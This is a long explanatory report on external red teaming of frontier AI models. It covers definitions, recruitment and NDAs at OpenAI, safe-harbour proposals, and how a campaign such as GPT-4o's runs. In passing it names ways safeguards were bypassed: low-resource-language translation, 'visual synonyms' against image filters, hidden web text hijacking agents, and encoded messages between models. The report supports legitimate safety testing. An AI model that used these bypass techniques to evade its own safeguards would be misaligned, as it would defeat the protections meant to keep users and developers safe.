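# Independent red-teamers and frontier AI developers: how the work, the careers and the conflicts of interest work

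## What external red teaming is and who does it

Red teaming means testing a system by deliberately looking for harmful, faulty or unwanted behaviour, as an adversary would. In AI, the system is usually a language model or an image generator, and much of the work consists of typing prompts. The tester asks for something the model should refuse, rephrases the request if it refuses, tries another angle, and records what happened. External red teaming is the same work done by people who are not employees of the company that built the model. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among them), often invite external testers to try a model before its release, while there is still time to make changes. Some are paid and others work for free.

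Most red-teaming exercises have four steps, according to *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025). Organisers gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, ask them to draw out undesirable behaviour, and then analyse the evidence to fix the model and test later ones. Outsiders can find the flaws, but the developer has to fix them. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) stresses that the exercise is only a performance unless somebody tracks each flaw, ranks it, reduces the risk and checks that the repair broke nothing else.

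### Origins

The term "red teaming" comes from military war games, in which American "blue teams" fought enemy "red teams". It spread to computer security, where it has a fairly settled meaning: people with offensive hacking skills try to get into a particular network or building using a real attacker's methods. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces this history and finds the meaning much less settled in AI. The paper came out of a workshop that CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, held in December 2024, where participants agreed that there were no best practices yet.

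Part of the trouble is that success is harder to recognise. A hacker who reaches the payroll server has succeeded, but a tester who gets a chatbot to describe a famous historical poisoning may or may not have. Somebody must first decide what counts as a failure. People also use "red teaming" for capability elicitation, which means finding out what a model can do. A biologist who asks a model to plan an experiment, to see how good the plan is, isn't attacking the model. Most of the CSET participants considered adversarial methods part of the definition, though some practitioners disagree.

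### How it differs from benchmarks and audits

An evaluation is any organised measurement of a model's capabilities, risks or safeguards, and red teaming is one kind. The most familiar kind of evaluation is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Anyone can run a benchmark on two models and compare the scores, but the findings of two red teams are hard to compare. In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published draft guidance titled *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. It recommends automated benchmarks particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or money, and states that they cannot meet every objective of an evaluation.

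A fixed test misses whatever its designer did not think of, and it can be gamed. In *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023) give the example of Volkswagen, which designed cars to meet emissions limits only while regulators were testing them. They want outside testers to bring a "searching attitude" and look for capabilities and faults that nobody has listed yet.

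In a small pilot, NIST (2025) tested chatbot applications with prompts written in advance, with people who used them for ordinary purposes, and with red-teamers instructed to make the safeguards fail. In one task, the red-teamers tried to get an application to reveal television plot spoilers it was supposed to withhold, a harmless stand-in for private or dangerous information. On a ten-point scale where higher means riskier, annotators gave a travel planner 0.72 on the prepared prompts and 3.52 under red teaming. They gave a meal planner 6.30 on the prepared prompts and 3.74 under red teaming. The sizes of these gaps are weak evidence because the prepared lists had at most eight prompts and the annotators answered more questions about the red-teaming conversations. Still, the two methods produced different scores for the same application, and neither consistently produced the higher one.

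An audit checks claims or procedures against a standard and gives a verdict on whether the company did what it said it would do, or what a rule requires. A red-teamer reports examples of problems found in the model. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) treats the two as separate tools for outside scrutiny, with auditors examining a developer's risk assessments and expert red-teamers working on the model itself. Few standards worth auditing against existed for frontier models when both papers appeared, which is one reason Anderljung, Smith and colleagues compare the ideal outside tester to a scientist rather than an auditor.

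According to CSET, red teaming can prove that a system has a weakness but not that it has none. A clean result means that the team found nothing serious with the access and time it had.

### Official definitions

Most American documents use a definition of AI red teaming from Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). President Biden signed the order in October 2023, and it is no longer in force. It defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", which testers frequently carry out under controlled conditions and together with the company that built the system. It added that dedicated teams using adversarial methods do most of this work, and that the flaws include harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and the risk of misuse. The Center for Cybersecurity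 Policy's *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order* points out that this definition departs far from security usage because it also covers flaws that aren't security flaws and testing that isn't adversarial.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, through *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025). NIST's glossary entry for *artificial intelligence red-teaming* still repeats the first sentence of Biden's definition almost word for word, but omits the second. The entry comes from *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), which NIST produced to support the order.

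The NIST definition does not require the tester to be an outsider. *AI Red Teaming*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines the term as third-party evaluation of an AI system's safety and security. So when a company announces that it has red-teamed a model, it may mean that outsiders tested it or that its own staff did, and either would fit NIST's definition.

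### How outside testing grew

OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) dates the company's external red teaming to early 2022, when it engaged outside experts to test the image generator DALL-E 2. This work built on preliminary risk assessments of two earlier systems, GPT-3 and Codex. Red teaming of GPT-4 began later in 2022, followed by GPT-4's image-reading version and DALL-E 3 in 2023, and GPT-4o and o1 in 2024. OpenAI described the red teaming of each of these later models in a system card, the document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. The fullest account of OpenAI's practice is *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, by four of its staff (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024).

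The expertise OpenAI sought in red-teamers changed with the product. For GPT-4, it gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and the risk that a model might act autonomously or seek power. For DALL-E 3, it needed people who knew about misleading images and biased representation. By the time of o1, the areas tested included resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards), the planning of real-world attacks, and AI research.

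It is harder to say when the other large developers began external red teaming. Ahmad and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Anthropic researchers on red teaming language models, a 2023 article by Google about its AI red team, and guidance from Microsoft that they date to 2024. These are publication dates, and a company may have let outsiders in earlier or may have been writing about its own staff. Firmer evidence comes from July 2023, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all signed voluntary commitments at the White House that called for external red teaming. Fifteen companies had signed by the time Anderljung, Smith and colleagues wrote later that year. Meta had thus promised outside testing by July 2023, but it may have started earlier or later.

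Some red teaming is now automated. In 2024 OpenAI described training one model to attack another, rewarding it for attacks that worked and for attacks unlike those already tried. OpenAI added the second reward because automated attackers tend either to repeat themselves or to produce new attacks that fail. Human testers were still better at producing varied attacks, and OpenAI expected the two methods to complement each other.

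### The kinds of outsider

Six sorts of people do this work from outside, and they differ in who pays them and whom they answer to.

- An invited individual expert, such as a chemist, a lawyer or a speaker of a language the developer's staff do not know, works for a fee from the developer or for nothing, and answers to the developer under whatever agreement the two have signed.
- An academic group lives mostly on university money and research grants, and answers to its university and to the reviewers of its papers.
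- A commercial testing firm bills the developer and answers to it as a client.
- A non-profit evaluator typically lives on donations and grants and answers to its board and funders, though it still needs the developer's consent to see an unreleased model.
- A government institute spends public money and answers to ministers or to the head of an agency.
- A contest or bounty entrant gets paid only for a success, out of money that the developer or a sponsor has put up, and answers to the published rules.

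These categories overlap in practice. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest to attack AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. CAISI produced the resulting paper with the UK AI Security Institute, the security company Gray Swan and several frontier developers. Entrants in such a contest belong to none of these organizations, but the companies whose models they attack help publish the results.

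Public funding doesn't guarantee access to models either. Britain gave its Frontier AI Taskforce £100 million in 2023 so that neutral parties could assess the risks. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* reports a later US order that sets up classified tests of models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access 30 days before a planned release. Testers under that framework answer to the government, but they get access only if the developer agrees.

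### What OpenAI wants from outsiders

A developer can red-team with its own employees, so it needs some reason to bring in strangers. Ahmad and colleagues give four.

The first reason is to discover new risks. Testers of GPT-4o's speech found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. The second is to stress-test mitigations, which are measures meant to reduce a risk, such as training a model to refuse or filtering its output. Testers of the DALL-E systems found that certain descriptions, which OpenAI calls visual synonyms, got past the defences against sexually explicit pictures, and OpenAI strengthened those defences before it released the system. The third is to bring in knowledge that the developer's staff lack. For example, scientists assessed how well o1 could develop protocols for biological experiments, and where it fell short. The fourth is to provide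 independent assessment. OpenAI's staff write that outside experts make the results more trustworthy because they reduce "real or perceived conflicts of interest".

Of the uses of external red teaming, only independent assessment depends on the tester's independence. For the others, the developer can check whatever the tester reports, although a tester with something to lose may search less hard. Anyone at OpenAI could replay the prompts that got past DALL-E's filters and see that they worked, whether an employee, a customer or a shareholder had found them. A developer can also check a newly reported risk or a chemist's correction.

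Independent assessment is meant to provide trust, which people need most when they can't check the findings themselves, such as when a tester reports finding little or calls a flaw minor. Red teaming cannot show that a model has no flaws, so someone who reads that outside experts found no serious problem has to rely on what is known about how long the experts had, what they were free to examine, and what they stood to lose by reporting bad news. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) accepts that companies may use red teaming effectively behind closed doors, but says that presenting it as a cure for every possible risk verges on "security theater".

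Anderljung, Smith and colleagues assess how independent invited outsiders are by looking at who controls four things: the choice and pay of the testers, the scope and methods of the testing, access to the model, and what happens to the results. They argue that a developer that decides on access can in effect veto the whole exercise. By the account in Ahmad and colleagues' OpenAI paper, the company keeps most of this control. It chooses the testers, its internal teams generally set the first priorities, it decides which version of the model the testers see, and it later determines which findings breach its policies. The outsiders have a modest power to widen the areas of testing as they go. This arrangement is well suited to finding faults but much less suited to vouching for a model. Ahmad and colleagues partly concede this when they call for thresholds set by somebody outside the company.

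It also describes a conflict of interest for the red-teamers themselves. They often have research interests or other stakes beyond the job, and months of early access to a model may give them an unfair advantage in research or business.

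## How outsiders are recruited and what they agree to

In September 2023 OpenAI invited experts from around the world to apply to its Red Teaming Network, a standing pool of outside testers. Until then the company had selected testers separately before each major release.

### The Red Teaming Network

OpenAI's call listed 26 fields, including chemistry, biology and cybersecurity but also anthropology, child safety, finance, law and linguistics. Applicants needed no experience with AI. OpenAI wanted demonstrated expertise in a relevant field, a passion for AI safety, and a range of countries, languages and backgrounds. Its criteria also included "no conflicts of interest", which it did not define. A strict reading would have excluded many of the people best placed to help, given the outside stakes that Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge.

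Joining the network did not guarantee work. OpenAI decided when to call on members and chose those who suited each campaign (one bounded effort to test a given model, product or risk). It planned to emphasise new perspectives in later campaigns. A member might contribute as little as five to ten hours in a year, and OpenAI paid only for time spent on a project. Between campaigns, members could discuss red teaming in general with each other.

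Applications closed on December 1, 2023. OpenAI wrote then that it might reopen them for future rounds, but the current version of the call still lists them as closed. The company continued to use large groups of outsiders. According to OpenAI's entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, more than 100 external red-teamers worked on GPT-4o before its launch. They came from 29 countries, spoke a total of 45 languages, and had access for several months to successive snapshots, which are versions of the model saved during development. The entry gives a single total for outside testers, so it is unclear how many came from the network.

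### Other ways in

Since the network closed to applicants, OpenAI has opened several narrower routes. In late 2024, *Early access for safety testing* invited safety and security researchers to apply to test the company's next frontier models before release. The company described this as a complement to the network. It also runs occasional private bounty campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risk, which researchers can apply to join. Some people have become testers through a customer preview, in which a developer gives selected customers early access in return for feedback on the product.

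OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes another route, subject-matter expert probing. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI gave a panel of experts a "helpful-only" model, which answers even harmful requests. The experts worked through biological scenarios they devised themselves and scored how much the model would help someone like them and how much it would help a novice. OpenAI doesn't call this red teaming, a term it reserves for attacks on safeguards. A biologist who might have applied to the Red Teaming Network in 2023 could now do similar work under another name.

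These programmes let OpenAI choose from a wider range of applicants, but those it rejects may never learn why. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) report a strong impression among researchers that knowing somebody at OpenAI helps an applicant get into its access programmes, while people without connections may hear nothing back. They base this on informal conversations among themselves and their colleagues, so it shows what researchers believe rather than how OpenAI decides. They acknowledge that a backlog of applications may be part of the explanation.

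Recruitment at other developers is harder to follow. Longpre and colleagues reported that in early 2024 Anthropic had a limited early-access programme for researchers and Google had no researcher access programme for Gemini. Leonard Tang, who runs the testing firm Haize Labs, told Sherwood News for *The crash test dummies for new AI models* that Anthropic was doing external red teaming "all the time", though Anthropic was also one of his customers.

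In *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, asked developers directly whether they had commissioned independent organisations to test a model for dangerous capabilities before its release. xAI said no. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI said yes, but explained that it intended to share its model with certain organisations, which it preferred not to name. OpenAI named five: the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. The question was about organisations, so a developer could answer no and still have invited individuals.

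Few developers have promised in writing to hire people to look for risks that nobody has listed yet. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve companies and found that most came near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. They acknowledge that a company may do more than its policy commits it to. But an outsider seeking to do open-ended testing usually has no published commitment to cite.

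### What testers sign

Members of OpenAI's Red Teaming Network worked under a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids the tester to reveal specified information. In its call for applicants, OpenAI warned that projects might stay confidential "for an indefinite period", but it did not include the agreement. In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with the third parties that assess its models before release. Most of the testers it discusses are organisations, and network members may sign something different, but the excerpts are a useful guide to what OpenAI asks for.

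The agreement defines confidential information broadly, covering OpenAI's technology, products, finances and customers, as well as the tester's own work product and the terms of the agreement itself. Without permission, a tester could not show the contract to a journalist or describe a flaw they had found. The tester may use the information only to do the job, which rules out building a product on it. The usual exceptions apply to information that is already public, that the tester already had, or that someone else was entitled to pass on.

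One excerpt ends the duty of confidence two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, which stay confidential for as long as they remain trade secrets. This appears to conflict with the network's "indefinite period". OpenAI may have changed its terms since 2023 or may use different terms for different people. The excerpt also uses different names for the parties than the other excerpts do, which suggests that it comes from a separate contract. If the behaviour of an unreleased model counts as a trade secret, the two-year limit may make little difference. The same excerpt allows disclosures that a law or court order requires, provided the tester tries to limit them and lets OpenAI take part in the proceedings. This exception does not cover a tester who chooses to warn a regulator without being required to.

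What a tester may publish depends on which version of the model they tested. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI said that evaluators may publish without approval if they test the released model independently, but that results from the red-teaming period are covered by the NDA or need prior approval. The contract treats a snapshot and its outputs as non-public if the snapshot has not been released to the public by the proposed publication date. Testers often work on snapshots that are never released, so even after the finished model launches, they need permission to publish what they found in the earlier ones. They can look for the same flaw in the public model, but if OpenAI has fixed it, they cannot demonstrate it there and still need permission to describe the version that had it.

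Outside testers need OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything, and the approval covers only non-commercial uses such as research and teaching. OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and several evaluation organisations have published reports after such a review. But the approval clause does not limit OpenAI to refusing on those two grounds. OpenAI also makes the final decision about what appears in its system cards, though it told the Future of Life Institute that it shows evaluators any summary of their findings before release.

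Testers have more freedom outside the project. According to the call for the Red Teaming Network, membership does not stop them from publishing their own research or taking other work. This matters to academics, who could hardly accept a few paid hours a year if it meant staying silent about the whole subject.

OpenAI states that it offers compensation to every third-party assessor, as money or as credits for using its models, and that no payment depends on the results. Some assessors decline it. Paying the same amount whatever the results removes the most obvious incentive to please OpenAI, but assessors may still hope to be invited back, which is also OpenAI's decision. Ahmad and colleagues include fair pay, informed consent and mental health support in a short list of protections for testers, because spending their days thinking like an attacker and reading harmful output can harm them.

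The published excerpts contain nothing about credit, but in practice OpenAI publishes the names of the people and organisations that took part. Being listed shows that someone tested the model, but not what they found or whether they agree with the company's account of it. According to Ahmad and colleagues, the developer decides how much else to disclose, such as which versions the outsiders tested and when.

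### What testers say about it

Sherwood News interviewed four people who had red-teamed OpenAI's GPT models. Two asked to remain anonymous because of the NDA they had signed, even though their remarks were fairly mild and OpenAI names its testers publicly. According to the article, these agreements usually cover certain specifics of the vulnerabilities that testers observe, which sounds narrower than the contract language OpenAI published a year later. Either the two testers' agreements were broader than the article's description, or the testers did not want to test the limits.

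One tester said they worked through five or six versions of GPT-4o in three months, with specific functions to test in each. A GPT-4 tester described the staff in charge as "a bunch of very busy people trying to do infinite work". Most of the red-teamers agreed that OpenAI listened to their feedback and made changes to address the problems they found.

These accounts are broadly favourable and fit what OpenAI says about itself. But there are few of them, and they come from people whom OpenAI had selected, who were still bound by an NDA, and who might have hoped to work for the company again. A tester with a serious complaint about an unreleased model would have had the most to lose by giving details. The interviews are therefore decent evidence of what the work is like day to day, but much weaker evidence that nothing went badly wrong.

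### Testing without an invitation

Anyone with an account can test a released model without asking the developer, signing an NDA or getting approval to publish, but they usually break the developer's usage policy. All seven companies that Longpre and colleagues examined had a policy that prohibited certain requests, and breaking it also broke the terms of service. These policies prohibit much of a red-teamer's ordinary work, including getting past safeguards and drawing out hate speech or abusive images. The company may close the tester's account or go to court.

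Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and, most often, Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. They withheld most details to protect the researchers. The one case they describe is that of a co-author, the artist Reid Southen, who had reported with Gary Marcus that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or justification. Suspensions without refunds soon cost a user hundreds of dollars, and bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open a new account. In its terms, Midjourney also warned anyone whose knowing copyright infringement cost it money: "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You."

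OpenAI, by contrast, was often lax about enforcement. But researchers could not know in advance whether a company would enforce its rules, and losing an account over one project meant losing it for all their others. Longpre and colleagues report that researchers responded by picking milder topics, staying with text when images would have been more provocative, or telling only close contacts what they had found. Many worked on Meta's Llama 2, which they could download and attack on their own computers. The authors admit that their sample is skewed, since they talked to people who went ahead with the research and not to those whom the rules had put off.

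Red-teamers are less likely to be sued than to lose their accounts, but a lawsuit would cost them more. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who accesses a computer without authorisation or goes beyond what they were authorised to do. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows suits against people who get round technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. It is not settled how either law applies to a person who talks a chatbot out of its safeguards, but companies have used such laws against security researchers. A less direct example comes from generative AI. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

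### The safe-harbour proposal

A safe harbour is a promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test in good faith and follow stated rules. Security researchers already had some such promises, but only for traditional faults such as unauthorised access to accounts. In March 2024 Longpre and colleagues asked AI developers to extend them to any flaw in a model's behaviour, including everything the usage policy forbids. They proposed separate commitments not to sue and not to suspend accounts, because a promise not to sue is of little use to a researcher who has lost access to the model.

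Under the legal commitment, a developer would treat good-faith research as authorised access, not bring copyright-circumvention claims over it, and waive any terms of service that conflict with it. Under the technical commitment, the developer would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, explain any suspension and allow an appeal, and not restrict research just because the findings might hurt the company. In return, researchers would have to test only the systems in scope, leave other people's data alone, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

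The paper argues that terms of service deter honest researchers more than criminals, so the people who would report a flaw hold back while the people who would exploit it carry on. Outsiders working on released models had found a good deal that developers needed to know, for instance that translating a harmful request into a language with little training data could get it past GPT-4's safeguards. The paper also argues that invited testing doesn't replace this work, because the company picks the testers.

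People with bad intentions could abuse a safe harbour by claiming, when caught, that they were doing research. To limit this, a court or reviewer would decide on protection only afterwards, based on what the person had done, and would refuse it to anyone who had broken the law or ignored the disclosure rules. This works well for lawsuits, which can wait, but less well for decisions about suspending accounts. A developer that sees somebody asking for help with a pathogen has to decide at once whether to cut them off, and it cannot take back an answer the model has already given.

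The paper suggests two ways round this difficulty. Universities or other trusted bodies could vet researchers and issue them traceable access keys, taking responsibility for any misuse. Or researchers could register their plans beforehand, giving their names, affiliations, sensitive topics and timetable. If the developer's systems then flagged an account, staff would look for a matching registration and could suspend the account if they found none. Otherwise, they would check that the activity fitted the plan, that the researcher belonged to a recognised institution, and that there was no sign the disclosure rules had been broken. Researchers who were suspended anyway could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer.

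Registration would make impostors easier to spot, but it favours people with an employer to vouch for them. An artist working on his own, like Southen, would struggle to pass the affiliation test. The paper also acknowledges that its proposal needs a fuller response to counterarguments and better evidence about its effects on misuse. A company can promise not to sue, but it can't protect anyone from prosecution, and generating some kinds of image is a crime in some countries whatever the motive.

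### What developers have adopted

OpenAI acted first. In January 2024, after reading an early draft of the proposal, it widened its safe harbour to include "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although Longpre and colleagues still found the boundaries unclear. At that time Anthropic and Meta protected only security research, and both kept the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues considered that right the most important thing to change, because a company embarrassed by a finding would decide whether the researcher deserved protection. Cohere allowed deliberate attacks on its models as long as the tester reported the harmful results immediately and used them only to document the attack.

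A safe harbour protects the researcher but does not ensure that the report reaches anyone who can act on it. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre and another group of co-authors, proposes that the finder fill in a standard flaw report, so that the developer can reproduce the problem and judge its urgency. The report would go to a disclosure programme that accepts a wide range of flaws and offers legal protection. Shared infrastructure would then pass it to others the flaw may affect, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on a competitor's. Software security has had similar channels for years.

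OpenAI has expanded its public reporting channel, but it excludes jailbreaks, which are what uninvited testers most often find. In March 2026 the company launched a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that do not qualify as ordinary security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). It accepts, for example, reports that hidden text on a website can hijack a user's AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time. OpenAI decides case by case whether to reward flaws outside the listed categories that lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix. Someone who gets dangerous biological advice out of a model would normally have to wait for one of the private campaigns and apply to join it.

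## What happens in a red-teaming campaign

In a white paper published in November 2024, Ahmad and colleagues divide a campaign at OpenAI into four steps. The company chooses the testers, decides which versions of the model they will see, gives them instructions and tools, and turns their results into evaluations that it can run again on later models. A few months before the paper appeared, OpenAI held its main round of outside testing for GPT-4o, a model that can hold a spoken conversation. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) shows how the steps worked in that round, with dates, numbers of testers and results.

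### Choosing the people

OpenAI's staff start with threat modelling, which means asking what harm might result from the new model, who might suffer it, and who or what would cause it. They draw on early test results, known problems with content and guesses about how people will use the model. Ideally, each area of testing then gets its own questions. In cybersecurity, testers might ask whether the model makes an attack faster, cheaper or possible for someone with less expertise. In law and medicine, they might ask whether it has become overconfident or invents more citations.

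These questions determine whom OpenAI needs. It needs a biologist for a question about laboratory protocols, and people who differ in age, gender, education, country and language for a question about how a product treats its users. The GPT-4o testers listed expertise in fields including biometrics, child safety and steganography (hiding messages inside other content). They also had varied voices and accents, and OpenAI used data from their sessions to build tests of how well the model served different speakers.

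Developers don't bring in outsiders for every question. If a trusted benchmark exists, running it is cheaper than assembling a team. OpenAI may also keep testing in-house when outside access would raise legal problems or expose its intellectual property. Outsiders are most useful when a model can do something new and nobody yet knows what a good benchmark would measure.

### Choosing the version of the model

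Developers add safeguards to a model in layers. Post-training, which follows the initial training on large amounts of data, makes the model more useful and teaches it to refuse some requests. The company then adds system-level safeguards, such as filters on user inputs and model outputs. After release, it monitors use and acts against accounts that break the rules. Leonard Tang of Haize Labs told Sherwood News that at most companies the safety training and guardrails come towards the end, so an outsider who joins early tests something quite different from what the public will use.

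Ahmad and colleagues describe four levels of access:

| What testers get | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| A snapshot without mitigations | Emerging capabilities, and the risk before anyone has added safeguards | Whether the safeguards work, or everything the finished model will be able to do |
| A snapshot with some mitigations | Whether the model itself refuses, and what post-training has added to its capabilities | How safe the released product will be |
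| A snapshot with model-level and system-level mitigations | Whether the filters around the model work too | How monitoring and enforcement will deal with real users |
| The released product | How all the safeguards work together, including enforcement and connections to outside tools | Problems in time to fix them before release |

An early snapshot of a model is the best place to look for new dangers because no safeguard hides them. But the results may soon be out of date, because the model improves or a later safeguard deals with the problem. Early snapshots can also make a model look weaker than it is. Without post-training, a model is harder to use and less helpful, so a chemist who finds it poor at chemistry may have tested it too soon. Providing early snapshots also takes extra engineering work, since OpenAI doesn't always train them or make them available by default.

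The GPT-4o campaign moved through several of these levels. In the first phase, 10 people tested early versions of the model. Each conversation was limited to one prompt and one reply, so they could not have found faults that appear only in long conversations. In the second phase, 30 people tested versions with early mitigations, and some conversations ran to several turns. In the third, 65 people tested improved mitigations. In the last, 65 people spoke to near-final versions in real time through OpenAI's iPhone app. The four groups add up to 170, but OpenAI counts "more than 100" testers, so some may have taken part in more than one phase.

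The tester who told Sherwood News about working through five or six versions in three months had, on average, a little over two weeks for each. That is enough time to try many prompts, but the tester had to keep starting again on a model whose behaviour might have changed.

### Instructions and tools

Before they start, testers usually receive a description of the model or product and its existing safeguards, a guide to the testing interface, a list of priority risks, and directions for recording what they find. The amount of further instruction depends on what OpenAI wants to learn.

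When OpenAI is looking for unknown risks, it often gives testers open-ended instructions. A structured campaign may specify the areas to test, the kind of attacker to imagine and the format for results. Structured results are easier to compare and reuse, but a set list gives testers less room to find unexpected risks. OpenAI combined the two approaches for GPT-4o. It asked testers to explore the model's capabilities, assess new risks and try to defeat the mitigations as they developed, with particular attention to speech.

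The interface also affects what testers find. An API lets software send requests directly to the model, so a tester with programming skills can run many prompts automatically. The ordinary product shows what a customer would experience. A specialised feedback platform can display several responses to the same prompt side by side, with set questions about each. Ahmad and colleagues observe that an interface like ChatGPT's encourages exploration, while one designed for labelling data guides people through specific tasks and produces tidier records. The GPT-4o testers used an internal tool in the first three phases. In the last phase they talked to the model through the phone app, then reviewed and tagged the conversations in the internal tool.

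### What a written finding contains

A finding usually includes the prompt and the model's response, or the whole conversation if the problem took several turns to appear, so OpenAI's staff can try to reproduce the problem. The tester assigns the finding to a category, rates the risk on a scale such as low, medium or high, and adds notes explaining the rating to staff who may not know the field. For example, a doctor who reports that a model recommended a dangerous combination of drugs might explain that a patient would have no way of noticing the error.

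A three-point scale leaves a lot to the tester's judgement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 sets out more specific criteria for judging a jailbreak's severity: how much it adds to what an attacker could already do, how many different tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. A jailbreak that gets one harmful answer through a long, carefully tailored conversation would score much lower than a short text that anybody could copy and use for many purposes.

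Written records are also incomplete, especially when the model speaks or operates other software. OpenAI scored most of GPT-4o's spoken answers from transcripts alone, which cannot show whose voice the model used. Ahmad and colleagues expect documentation to change as conversations become longer and models use more tools.

### Turning findings into evaluations

After a campaign, OpenAI's staff compare the findings with the company's policies, including its rules for users and its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. They decide whether a policy covers each example and, if so, whether the model broke it. If no policy applies, they decide whether to write one or change the behaviour they want from the model.

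Developers can then reuse the testers' prompts. Open-ended testing of DALL-E 3 had exposed gaps in how it handled misleading images, sexually explicit content and pictures of self-harm. OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts like the testers'. In DALL-E 3, a language model turns the user's request into a description, which the system uses to make a picture. OpenAI used a classifier, a program that sorts content into categories, to check whether this language model refused each bad request or rewrote it to comply with the policy.

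A finding that breaks no rule can also lead to an evaluation. Testers discovered that GPT-4 could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, which represents data as a string of ordinary characters. In response, OpenAI studied whether the model could encrypt or compress a message so that another model could recover it, a capability that might matter later.

Human campaigns take a lot of time and money, and Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that organisations with fewer resources may not be able to run them at scale. OpenAI can run automated evaluations on every later version of a model without calling the testers back, which spreads the expense. But the evaluations mostly check for faults similar to those the testers found, so OpenAI still needs another open-ended search when a model gains a new ability.

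### How OpenAI dealt with the copied voice

GPT-4o's unintended imitation of users' voices shows how a finding passes through these steps. OpenAI published a recording from the testing in which the model exclaims "No!" and then continues the tester's sentence in a voice resembling the tester's. Such incidents were rare. OpenAI linked some of them to short, often inaudible messages, which users tend to produce when they cough or when there is a lot of background noise.

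OpenAI already knew that criminals could use synthetic voices to impersonate people, but in this case nobody had asked the model to impersonate anyone. Ahmad and colleagues treat the incident partly as a safety risk and partly as a product fault, since the assistant was supposed to keep to its preset voice.

The company added two mitigations. In post-training, it trained the model on ideal answers in approved voices, which it had created with actors. The model could still start to imitate a user, but the company also built a separate classifier that checks the output voice while the model is speaking and cuts it off if it doesn't match the chosen preset.

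OpenAI then tested the classifier on other preset voices, on clips in which the model had copied a voice from the prompt, and on various human recordings. The classifier caught every meaningful departure from the correct voice. In English, 96% of its alarms were correct, compared with 95% in a sample of other languages. False alarms would end some users' conversations unnecessarily, and OpenAI acknowledged that this could happen more often outside English. The testers' recordings were useful here too, because they included several languages and showed that the classifier worked better in some than in others.

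OpenAI concluded that the remaining risk was minimal. The results support that conclusion for the kinds of recording it tested, but they come from its own samples. A larger share of alarms could also be false in everyday use if real imitations are rarer there than in the test set. Even so, OpenAI had turned a strange incident into a test with a numerical result, which it could repeat after every change to the model.

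Another problem from the same campaign was harder to fix. A tester used a jailbreak to make an early version of the model infer a sensitive trait from someone's voice. OpenAI trained the model to refuse questions that can't be answered from a voice, such as how intelligent the speaker is, and to answer questions about things like accent cautiously. Correct responses rose from 60% in the early version to 84% in the released one.

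### Where the process breaks down

Models often change after outsiders have tested them. For example, outside testers tried to get past the safeguards on an earlier snapshot of Claude Opus 5 than the one Anthropic released. Anthropic is confident that the results apply to the released model because its safeguards generally work the same way across snapshots, but readers have to rely on its judgement. The claim is plausible for a filter that runs separately from the model, but less so for refusals that depend on the model's training.

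A product can also change after release while the model stays the same. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3 and by September 29 had added an appendix about dots, a line of always-on agents that run on the model. An agent that works continuously can cause harm in ways that a chatbot cannot, so testing the original product is little help in judging the agent's risks.

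Testers and developers may disagree about whether a behaviour is a fault. Ahmad and colleagues accept that outsiders' expectations of safe behaviour can differ from those of the company that releases the model. They say OpenAI considers the results carefully, but the company settles the disagreement. If it decides a behaviour is acceptable, it has no reason to build an evaluation for it, and there may be no public record of the tester's objection.

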